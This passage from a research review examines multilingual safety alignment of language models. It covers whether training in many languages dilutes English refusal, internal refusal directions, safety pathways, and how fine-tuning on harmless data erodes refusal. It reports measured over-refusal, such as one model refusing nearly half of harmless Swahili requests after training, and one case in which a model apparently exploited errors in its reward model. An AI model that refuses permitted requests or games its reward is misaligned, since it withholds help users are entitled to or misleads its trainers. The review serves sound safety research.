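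Small models trained on 100 billion tokens may also write too poorly for a realistic safety test. A cheaper design could start from Olmo's pretrained model, whose data and training code are public. Researchers would train one copy further on many languages and another on the same amount of English, then apply Olmo's alignment recipe to both. To preserve the first copy's English, they would need to mix some English into its new training text. This would test the effect of adding languages late in pretraining, which may differ from the effect of including them from the start.

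## Does spreading alignment training over more languages weaken it?

Alignment training takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can take one pretrained model, align copies of it on different sets of languages and compare the results. Because the copies share a size, a developer and a pretraining history, these experiments come closer to testing for dilution than any comparison of finished models does. An experiment in which English keeps all its examples can show different things from one in which English loses some to the other languages.

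### Splitting 50,000 preferences among 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, ran an early controlled test of a fixed budget. They started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model trained on 23 languages in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but without preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected answers from two other Cohere models. They then used a reward model, which scores answers, to select the better answer in each pair.

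The team compared two preference optimisation methods, DPO and RLOO. DPO learns from the fixed pairs. In RLOO, the model writes two new answers to each prompt as it trains, and the reward model scores both. RLOO then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely.

GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's answers against the original Aya's on 200 general requests per language. The table gives each trained model's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses, so zero means no improvement.

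| Training prompts | English prompts | English, DPO | 23-language average, DPO | English, RLOO | 23-language average, RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 50,000 | 18.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | 10,000 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | about 2,200 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 10,000 | 26.5 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

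With DPO, going from one language to 23 on a fixed budget more than halved the gain in English, while the average gain rose steadily. This is consistent with dilution from a shortage of examples, but the English loss appeared only at the last step, when English prompts fell from 10,000 to 2,200. Cutting them from 50,000 to 10,000 did no harm. With RLOO, English did better with 2,200 English prompts and 22 other languages than with 50,000 English prompts.

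Each English score is based on 200 prompts, so chance alone could move it by about 12 points in either direction. Both the fall from 18.5 to 8.0 under DPO and the rise from 9.0 to 25.0 under RLOO could therefore be luck. The averages are more precise because they use 23 times as many answers, although the prompts are mostly the same 200 in translation.

English has 10,000 prompts in both the second and fourth rows, so comparing them separates the effect of more languages from the effect of fewer examples. Adding 18 languages with 10,000 prompts each raised the English score from 22.0 to 26.5 under DPO and lowered it from 25.0 to 18.0 under RLOO, but neither change is large enough to rule out chance. The larger budget restored the English score under DPO, and there is no clear sign that the extra languages themselves harmed it.

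The RLOO run on 230,000 prompts showed another way in which added languages might do harm. The model got much worse after half a pass through the data, and the table shows results from the run's best point. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which are probably more common in low-resource languages. If so, each added language gives the model more opportunities to earn high scores for bad answers, whatever its capacity.

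Training in the 22 other languages also partly taught the model to avoid text that sounds translated. One of the two answers in each non-English pair was a machine translation from English, and the reward model rated the translated answer worse 91% of the time. Neither answer in the English pairs was a translation, so training in English did not teach this.

None of this measures safety. The test requests were ordinary ones, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the general quality of the answers.

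### An early failure in low-resource languages

The first results on safety were discouraging. Besides testing GPT-4, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, translated in full into ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful.

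| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in all ten | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version of the model | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning helped low-resource languages half as much as high-resource languages, and reinforcement learning then undid most of the benefit. This was largely because the reward model picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on one language at a time, training in a low-resource language helped neither the low-resource nor the high-resource languages.

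They concluded by elimination that the bottleneck was the small amount of low-resource language text in pretraining. Before alignment, the model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages. The gap opened during alignment even though every language had the same examples, so a shortage of alignment data could not explain it.

The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. When the team repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on text in several languages, the harmful rate was 2.4 percentage points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages. Extra text in low-resource languages should have helped those languages more. Also, after fine-tuning, only 28% of the model's answers in low-resource languages were relevant to the prompt, so the harmful rate there describes only that share of its output.

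### Safety training in 44 languages

Newer models trained on more safety data do much better. Neuwinger and colleagues used their template method to turn 2,000 harmful English requests into training data in 44 languages. They fine-tuned models on refusals of the harmful versions and helpful answers to the harmless ones, with general instructions making up almost three-quarters of the fine-tuning mix. They then applied DPO to pairs of each model's own answers. For Apertus-8B, more than 90% of those pairs concerned harmless requests, because the fine-tuned model hardly ever complied with a harmful one.

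The table shows three models before and after both steps, tested on direct harmful requests in 60 languages. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, all languages | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, all languages | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, before | 5.5% | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
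| Apertus-8B, after | 0.9% | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 9.9% | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 1.3% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, after | 0.3% | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% | 76.2% |

All three models became safer in English as well as on average, and none refused more harmless English requests. Models can therefore be trained for safety in 44 languages and still be very safe in English. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 examples, of which about 37,000 were harmful requests with refusals. That averages roughly 840 per language, which is surprisingly few, yet fine-tuning alone reduced Llama's unsafe-answer rate in English from 9.9% to 0.7%.

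These results can't show whether training on the other 43 languages made the model worse in English. Testing that would require a control trained on the same number of examples, all in English, and the team's tables of training results don't include one. Such a model might have reached 0.1% in English or refused fewer harmless requests.

They also don't refute Shen and colleagues on pretraining, because the models, the data and the method had all changed. Apertus had already learned more than 1,000 languages. Olmo is harder to reconcile with the pretraining explanation, since it is mainly an English model and its unsafe-answer rate still fell from 21.5% to 2.9%. But much of that drop came from refusing more requests of all kinds, harmless ones included. On the separation measure used earlier for finished models, Olmo got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones across all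 languages, scoring 2.7 before and after training, while Apertus improved from 2.5 to 3.7 and Llama from 2.7 to 3.7. In English, all three improved, with Olmo rising from 3.5 to 4.0. Olmo thus learned to tell the two kinds of request apart better in the language it knew best and mainly became more cautious in the others, which is roughly what we would expect from Shen and colleagues' account.

Fine-tuning caused most of the extra caution. It raised Olmo's average over-refusal rate across all languages to 28.4%, and DPO then lowered it to 19.8%. A check on Apertus and Llama suggests that many of these refusals were partial, because most of the increase that the main judge measured after fine-tuning disappeared when the team counted only outright refusals. Over-refusal also varied widely between languages. After both steps, Olmo refused 45.1% of harmless requests in Swahili, up from 0.3%.

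Accuracy in mathematics fell by 7 to 16 percentage points, but the multilingual safety data probably isn't the main cause. Neuwinger and colleagues also fine-tuned five pretrained models on that data without the general instructions. Mathematics improved in Olmo and Qwen3.5, barely changed in Llama and the newer Apertus, and fell only in the older Apertus, from 49.9% to 44.7%. They suspect the quality of the general instruction data instead.

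### Languages that the training left out

Sixteen of the 60 test languages were not in the safety training. After both steps, the unsafe-answer rate in these languages was nearly as low as in the 43 trained languages other than English.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
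| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

Developers therefore don't need to cover every language in safety training and can divide the data among fewer of them. The exceptions are mostly languages with little text. In Apertus, the rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa.

Including a language in safety training doesn't guarantee safer answers in that language either. Olmo's safety training included Amharic, yet its rate of unsafe answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Before training, Olmo may have written Amharic too badly to give usable harmful answers, in which case the training made it more fluent without making it refuse.

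Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained on far fewer languages. They used harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested ten languages, including six not used in training. Their method needs no written answers because one copy of the model acts as teacher to another. For a Bengali request, for example, the teacher receives the request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali, while the student receives only the Bengali. Training adjusts the student to predict the same next tokens as the teacher.

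Some tokens matter more than others. In a refusal, "cannot" decides the outcome and "the" does not. The method therefore weights each token:

weight = (1 − teacher's uncertainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's choice).

Uncertainty runs from 0 to 1. If the teacher's uncertainty is 0.1 and the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student instead gives that token a probability of 0.95, the weight is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The method then rescales the weights within each answer.

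An answer counted as a failure if it was unsafe or made no sense. On MultiJail, the average failure rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 21.2% to 2.0% when the student wrote the practice answers. The rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, though the training included neither language. Without the token weights, the average was 3.3%.

The overall average and the figures for the other eight languages imply that the failure rate for English and Chinese together averaged about 0.8% after training, down from 6.7%, so English can't have ended above roughly 1.6%. The model also kept its general knowledge and became slightly better at mathematics. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same four languages left an average failure rate of 8.5% and cut the score on a general knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%. Since the languages were the same, the loss of general knowledge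 evidently came from the training method.

Qwen3 8B shows the limits of this approach, because safety training can't teach a model to write Swahili. The model's failure rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8% when the teacher wrote the practice answers. Most of the remaining failures were nonsense, and only 6.7% of the answers were unsafe. Qin and colleagues also kept the set of training languages fixed, so they measured how well safety carries over to languages left out of training but didn't test whether adding a fifth or a twentieth training language would weaken it.

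### One language or twelve

Krasnodębska and colleagues varied the number of languages in their refusal experiments. Adding eleven European languages to English made their 70-billion-parameter model safer in those languages and left its safety in English almost perfect. They ran the same comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where limited capacity should matter more. The table gives unsafe-answer rates for both sizes. Each language had 2,889 examples whenever it was included.

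| Training languages | 8B, English | 8B, average of 12 | 70B, English | 70B, average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 74.7% | 59.4% | 81.1% | 67.9% |
| English only | 0.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.2% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| All except English | 2.5% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |

In English, the small model gave about 13 unsafe answers out of 1,400 after English-only training and about 17 after training in all twelve languages, too small a difference to count as dilution. The average unsafe rate across languages is more puzzling, because it rose when the other languages were added. It went from 2.0% to 5.8% in Polish and from 3.6% to 9.2% in Slovak, even though the training now included thousands of examples in each.

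Chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause of this than crowding, and the paper gives only one result for each mixture. The larger model shows no such effect, which would fit crowding, but training the small model on the eleven languages other than English gave it its lowest average and returned Polish and Slovak to 2.0% and 3.6%. If twelve languages were too many for the small model's capacity, eleven should have been nearly as bad. The paper's text describes training on all twelve languages as the safest option at both sizes, but its own figures contradict this for the small model.

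The small model's result after English-only training also looks better than it is. The share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, so many of the answers counted as safe may have been refusals in English. The large model almost always answered in the user's language.

The team then trained eleven more copies of the small model, each on 2,889 examples in a single language other than English. The differences between them therefore come from the language, not the number of examples.

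| Only training language | Unsafe answers in that language | Unsafe answers in English | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| German | 1.2% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 12.0% | 8.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 35.0% | 20.8% |

Training on French examples improved safety in English almost as much as training on English ones, but after training on Latvian examples, the model still answered more than a third of harmful English requests unsafely. In seven of the eleven other languages, including Latvian, English examples worked better than examples in the language itself, though this is probably partly because the model sometimes replied in English. Replacing some English examples with French ones should therefore reduce safety only slightly, while replacing them with Latvian ones could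 reduce it a good deal more.

Every training prompt in these experiments was harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, and the paper reports no over-refusal rate. Neuwinger and colleagues later found that a public Llama model trained on this dataset gave almost no unsafe answers to MultiJail requests in nine languages, only one of which, Italian, is among the twelve. Refusal may have carried over very well to Thai and Swahili, but because the training taught only refusal, the model may instead have become reluctant to answer anything sensitive.

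A much smaller project, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, 2026), also found that translated safety data can help English. Al Sahili fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 1,000 English safety examples, and then on versions translated into other languages. On one benchmark, the average share of safe answers across five languages was 66.0% with the English examples and 82.6% with translated prompts and reasoning. Safety in English often improved too. Al Sahili doesn't report whether the training sets were the same size, so extra examples could explain some of the gain.

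### A fixed budget in reasoning training

In their work on general answers, Dang and colleagues split a fixed number of examples among a growing number of languages. None of these safety studies reports doing the same. The closest large experiment is on reasoning. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic and mathematics puzzles. In GRPO, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training favours the attempts that scored above the model's average on that problem.

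Every run used 32,000 prompts, either all in one language or divided at random among eleven. The multilingual run therefore had about 2,900 English prompts. The table shows the average rise in accuracy across the nine models, in percentage points, on the kinds of puzzle used in training.

| Tested language | Trained on that language alone | Trained on English alone | Trained on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
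| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| German | 26.4 | 22.9 | 23.9 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Korean (held out) | not trained | 23.5 | 26.6 |

With a fixed training budget, every language did worse in the mixture than when all the training was in that language. English lost least, keeping 92% of its gain with 9% of its prompts, because training in the other languages helped it almost as much as training in English. Swahili lost more than a third of its gain but still did better than after training on English alone. This is mild dilution, caused by dividing the prompts among languages. Each result comes from a single run.

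However, some models that had already had post-training became much worse at difficult mathematics, which the puzzles didn't cover. Qwen3 4B's scores fell by an average of 16 points in the language it had just trained on and 21 points in others. Training on English alone mostly prevented the loss across the models studied. The multilingual mixture, which contained less English, was less effective, and some models still lost a lot. Scores on the practised puzzles didn't reveal these losses. A safety study that split its examples in the same way would therefore have to test kinds of harmful request that the training left out, in English as well as in the added languages.

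## Why does refusal carry over to some languages and not to others?

Refusal learned from safety training in English often carries over almost fully to Dutch or French but barely to Yoruba or Hausa. One possible explanation is crowding, where a model that stores many languages lacks the capacity to handle refusal well in all of them. Another is that the model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in some languages. Or it may distinguish them but still answer the harmful ones. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have examined models' internal activity as well as their answers.

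### What it means for refusal to be a direction

Each layer of a model represents every token in a request as an embedding, a point given by several thousand numbers. Researchers give the model many harmful and many harmless requests and average the points for each group at one layer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives an arrow pointing from the harmless group to the harmful group. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one such arrow largely determines whether a model refuses in English. Researchers call it the refusal direction, and the further a request lies along it, the more likely the model is to refuse.

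The invented figures below show how the direction can differ between languages, using two numbers per request instead of thousands.

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference | Cosine with English | Share of English signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 100% |
| Language A | (1, 4) | (3, 4) | (2, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| Language B | (1, 6) | (1, 8) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0% |

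Cosine similarity compares only where two arrows point. It is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The share of the English signal also takes length into account:

share = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so the share for Language A is 8 ÷ 16, or 50%. Language A's arrow points the same way as the English one but is half as long, so harmful requests move half as far towards refusal. In Language B, harmful requests differ from harmless ones as much as in Language A, but not in the way that leads to refusal in English.

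The two groups can overlap even when the arrow between their averages is long, because individual requests may scatter widely around those averages. The silhouette score measures this by comparing each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

### Parallel directions but uneven separation

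In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the same harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and compared the resulting refusal directions with the English one. In models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the directions were nearly parallel across languages. The models therefore seem to use much the same internal signal for refusal in German and Thai as in English, which is evidence against the idea that each added language needs its own space for refusal.

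The models separated harmful requests from harmless ones less well outside English. Wang and colleagues consider this a key reason the models answer harmful requests in other languages. The table compares the silhouette scores with the share of harmful requests that two of the models failed to refuse.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Llama 3.1 8B, not refused | Gemma 2 9B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, not refused |
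|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

In Gemma, the better the model separated harmful from harmless requests in a language, the more often it refused. But Llama failed to refuse most of the harmful Yoruba requests, even though it separated the two groups better in Yoruba than in German. The third model, Qwen2.5 7B, showed the same anomaly. The paper attributes this to harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group, which raises the silhouette score even though the group isn't well separated from the harmless one. The silhouette score alone therefore doesn't predict refusal. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so the finding of parallel directions mostly describes languages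 that the models know fairly well.

### A weak signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each in more natural local wording. The table gives the share of the English refusal signal that remained in the literal translations, measured at layer 16 of each model.

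| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |

The share is below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairs of language and model. The exception is Swahili in Llama, and native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili. A negative share means harmful requests lay slightly less far along the English direction than harmless ones.

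The local wording changed these figures by less than four percentage points. The arrows for the local wording were almost parallel to those for the literal translations, with cosines of 0.95 or more. Part of that similarity comes from the method, because both arrows start from the same harmless average.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no universal representation of harm that covers these languages. They call their evidence correlational because they measured the models' activity but did not change it to see whether refusals changed too.

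### Do the two studies conflict?

The two teams have no language in common except English, so both could be right. Their different measures, cosines for one and shares for the other, don't fully explain the difference in their results. A low share could come from a short arrow parallel to the English one, as in Language A, but the cosines in the 11 weak pairs were also close to zero, between −0.15 and 0.14, as in Language B.

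*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) applies Wang and colleagues' method to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and its results help to reconcile the findings. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Separation | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
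| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

The refusal direction in Belarusian was close to parallel with the English one, while those in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged. Belarusian has more text and tools available than the other three and is closely related to Russian. The directions therefore seem to be parallel in languages that a model has learned well, and to diverge in those it has hardly learned. This evidence comes from one model and a handful of languages, and Ivanova could only partially check the Bashkir translations.

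How closely a language's direction matches the English one also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova measured the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to it. Bashkir matched English best at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues measured every language at layer 16 for their main results, so they may have missed a signal that was stronger at other layers.

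A more serious problem is that Oppong and colleagues took their harmless requests from different collections for different languages, while Wang and colleagues translated one set into every language. The Twi examples came from a collection of translated sentences, for instance, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from a collection of instructions. The Twi arrow may therefore partly reflect the difference between a question and an ordinary sentence, which could turn it away from the English arrow even if the model recognised harm in Twi perfectly well.

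### Harm that registers without a refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested 23 languages using one translated set of requests. It covers two of the same languages, Swahili and Amharic, and the same Llama and Qwen models. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Refusal of harmless requests stayed at about 10% or less.

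The team built a single direction from ten high-resource languages and scored each request by how far along it the request lay. Even in low-resource languages, harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than their high-resource equivalents, so fewer of them reached the range where the model refuses.

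This conflicts with the African study. In both Llama and Qwen, Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests in Amharic scored lower on average than harmless ones, which is why their figures are negative, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests usually scored higher. The two teams measured neighbouring layers in Qwen (16 and 15), so the choice of layer probably isn't the reason. They also used different harmless requests, which are the more likely cause, although the harmful requests and the reference direction differed too. The figure of under 10% is therefore good evidence that something differs in these languages, but not a reliable measure of how much of the refusal signal is missing.

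Aziz and colleagues then tested whether a stronger signal would restore refusal. They trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's activity, and tuned it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. When the classifier flagged a request, they strengthened the signal. Refusal of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. The model's own parameters stayed the same, so it already had much of what it needed to refuse.

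The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them were harmful requests that the classifier had classified as harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly flagged as harmful but the model answered despite the stronger signal. The clearest case is Amharic in Qwen, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but the model still answered more than half of all harmful requests after the signal was strengthened.

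A classifier may detect harm in a model's activity, but that doesn't prove the model uses that information. The classifier might also be responding to differences in topic or style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different English sources. *Minionese* reduces these differences by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length. Harm remained easy to detect in most of its 18 languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu detection fell close to chance in the later layers. Failure to recognise harm therefore seems to be one reason refusal doesn't carry over to the languages with the least text, while in somewhat better-covered languages the model more often registers harm without refusing.

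Whether refusal carries over also depends on the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal works the same way across languages only in models that represent safety largely separately from the language of the text. It also reports that languages share safety features most in the middle layers, which fits the layer-swapping results for Korean.

### Shared safety pathways

If a refusal signal is too weak in Bengali, one remedy is to strengthen the parts of the model that carry it in both Bengali and English. Zhang, Xie and colleagues took this approach in the earlier work on safety neurons. They found that fewer than 0.3% of neurons served safety in both English and another language, and that models were safer in languages that shared more of these neurons with English.

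Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for connections between neurons as well as individual ones. They found what they call safety pathways in three steps:

1. In each language, they gave the model 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with answers. They listed the 3% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the refusals, then removed any that also ranked in the top 3% for ordinary answers.
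2. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests more than on ordinary ones, or if altering one clearly changed the other.
3. They compared the links in each language with those in English. The links found in both are the shared pathways.

Models were safer in languages with more shared pathways. Disrupting these pathways made the models much less safe, while disrupting the same number of random pathways made little difference. The disruption result is causal evidence, which the African study lacks.

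The team then trained only the parameters in the English safety pathways, which make up 0.46% to 0.71% of each model. The training data were harmful English requests paired with refusals, along with their translations. The table gives the average unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail.

| Model | Before training | All parameters trained | Random pathways trained | Safety pathways trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
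| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.1% | 24.5% | 26.9% | 8.3% |

Training the safety pathways gave the lowest rate in all three models. In Llama, however, training random pathways gave most of the same improvement. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, matched the pathway method in Gemma (2.5%) and came close in Llama (5.9%). Qwen was the only model in which training the safety pathways did much better than every alternative.

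Safety also carried over to languages that were left out of the training. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma five times, each time omitting a different language. The average unsafe-answer rate in the omitted languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Afrikaans had the smallest proportional drop, and Bengali had the highest remaining rate, at 7.3%. On a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell slightly in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen.

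### Why English examples alone did worse

Miao and colleagues also trained the same pathways on English examples only. In Gemma, this lowered the average MultiJail rate from 12.3% to 3.9%, compared with 2.3% after training on the mixed data. In Qwen, the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after mixed training. The paper lists Qwen's starting rate as 15.2%, but its other results suggest that it swapped the starting figures for its two tests. The correct figure is probably 22.8%, in which case English-only training did not lower the rate.

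The paper offers a mathematical explanation. For one small training step, the change in the model's loss on Bengali refusals is approximately

change in Bengali loss ≈ −η × (agreement + α × strength).

Here η is the step size. Agreement measures how much English and Bengali examples push the shared parameters in the same direction, and it is negative if they push in opposite directions. Strength measures how hard the Bengali examples push those parameters, and it can't be negative. α is the weight given to Bengali examples, and it is zero when all the examples are in English.

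If agreement is 1 and strength is 4, English examples alone improve Bengali by 1 unit, and adding Bengali examples with equal weight (α = 1) raises the improvement to 5. If agreement is −1 instead, English examples alone make Bengali worse, but the mixed data still improves it by 3. English training therefore helps Bengali only as far as the two languages already agree, while Bengali examples help directly.

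Similarly, adding Bengali examples can harm refusal in English only if they push the shared parameters against the English examples. Miao and colleagues measured something close to this agreement between languages by comparing how the shared neurons respond to harmful and ordinary requests in each language. In all three models, the responses for every language were positively aligned with those for English. The formula is an approximation for small steps and doesn't account for limits on capacity, but with these results it gives no reason to expect these languages to interfere with refusal in English.

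Refusal in English improved after training on several languages, even though the training used the same small set of parameters for all of them. The unsafe-answer rate for English requests in MultiJail fell from 14.6% to 1.3% in Llama and from 2.5% to 1.3% in Gemma. In the same Llama model, the Bengali rate fell from 49.5% to 10.8%. However, the paper gives no separate English score for the English-only version, so adding languages might still have made English refusal slightly worse than training on English alone would have.

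### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a developer adds Yoruba to a model that already refuses reliably in English. The explanations differ mainly in what they predict for English.

| Explanation | Refusal in English | Refusal in Yoruba | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Gets worse, especially in a small model | Weak | A larger model |
| Poor recognition of harm | Stays the same | Weak | More Yoruba text in pretraining |
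| Harm registers but doesn't trigger refusal | Stays the same | Weak | Some safety examples in Yoruba |

All three explanations predict weak refusal in Yoruba, so a gap there is not evidence of crowding. The studies of internal activity support the other two explanations, and the poor-recognition explanation is close to Shen and colleagues' argument that low-resource languages have too little pretraining text. But none of these studies compared models that had learned different numbers of languages, so they can't rule out crowding. The causes can also combine, since a model short of capacity might learn Yoruba too poorly to recognise harm in it.

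Researchers could test for crowding by adding the same measurements to the experiment outlined earlier, which varies only the number of pretraining languages. If crowding occurs, models trained on more languages should separate harmful English requests from harmless ones less well. This loss might appear before a model starts answering more harmful requests, because a request can move some way towards the harmless group and still get a refusal.

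## What happens to safety when a model is fine-tuned in another language afterwards?

Many languages are added to a model after it has been aligned. A group that wants a good Igbo assistant, for example, rarely trains one from scratch. It takes a model that another developer has aligned, mostly in English, and trains it further on Igbo text or ordinary Igbo instructions. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can then weaken in both languages, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. This can happen while the model still has capacity to spare, so weaker refusal in English is not necessarily dilution, even though it looks like it.

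### Why harmless data can undo refusal

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss on the current examples, not on earlier ones. If all the examples are Igbo news articles, training won't correct a change that improves the model's Igbo but weakens refusal, because none of the examples requires a refusal. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) drew attention to weakened safety after fine-tuning on harmless data. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a later experiment in which training on new or artificial languages weakened safety, although all the data was harmless.

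Safety seems easier to forget than other skills. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then an ability task, and repeated the training in the opposite order. The safety tasks included spotting toxic statements and answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and the ability tasks were science and common-sense questions. All the tasks were in English. Across nine pairs of tasks, training on the ability task second cut safety accuracy by an average of 17.9 percentage points, while training on the safety task second cut ability accuracy by 3.8. In the worst case, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell from 98% to 51%. None of the tasks involved refusing a harmful request, so the result may not fully apply to refusal.

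The same paper offers a mathematical explanation. If safety training has ended at a point where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the safety loss, then approximately

increase in safety loss ≤ ½ × sharpness × (distance moved)².

Sharpness measures how strongly the safety loss curves upwards around that point, in the direction where it curves most. Distance is how far later training moves the parameters. If the sharpness is 2 and the distance is 1, the loss can rise by at most 1. A sharpness of 8 raises that limit to 4, and doubling the distance quadruples either limit. Two of the three safety tasks ended at sharper points than the ability tasks. Sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though across only six tasks.

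Training on raw text can damage safety further because raw text lacks the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. An aligned model learned to refuse in conversations with these markers, and training on text without them may disrupt how it responds when they are present.

### The same harmless data in nine languages

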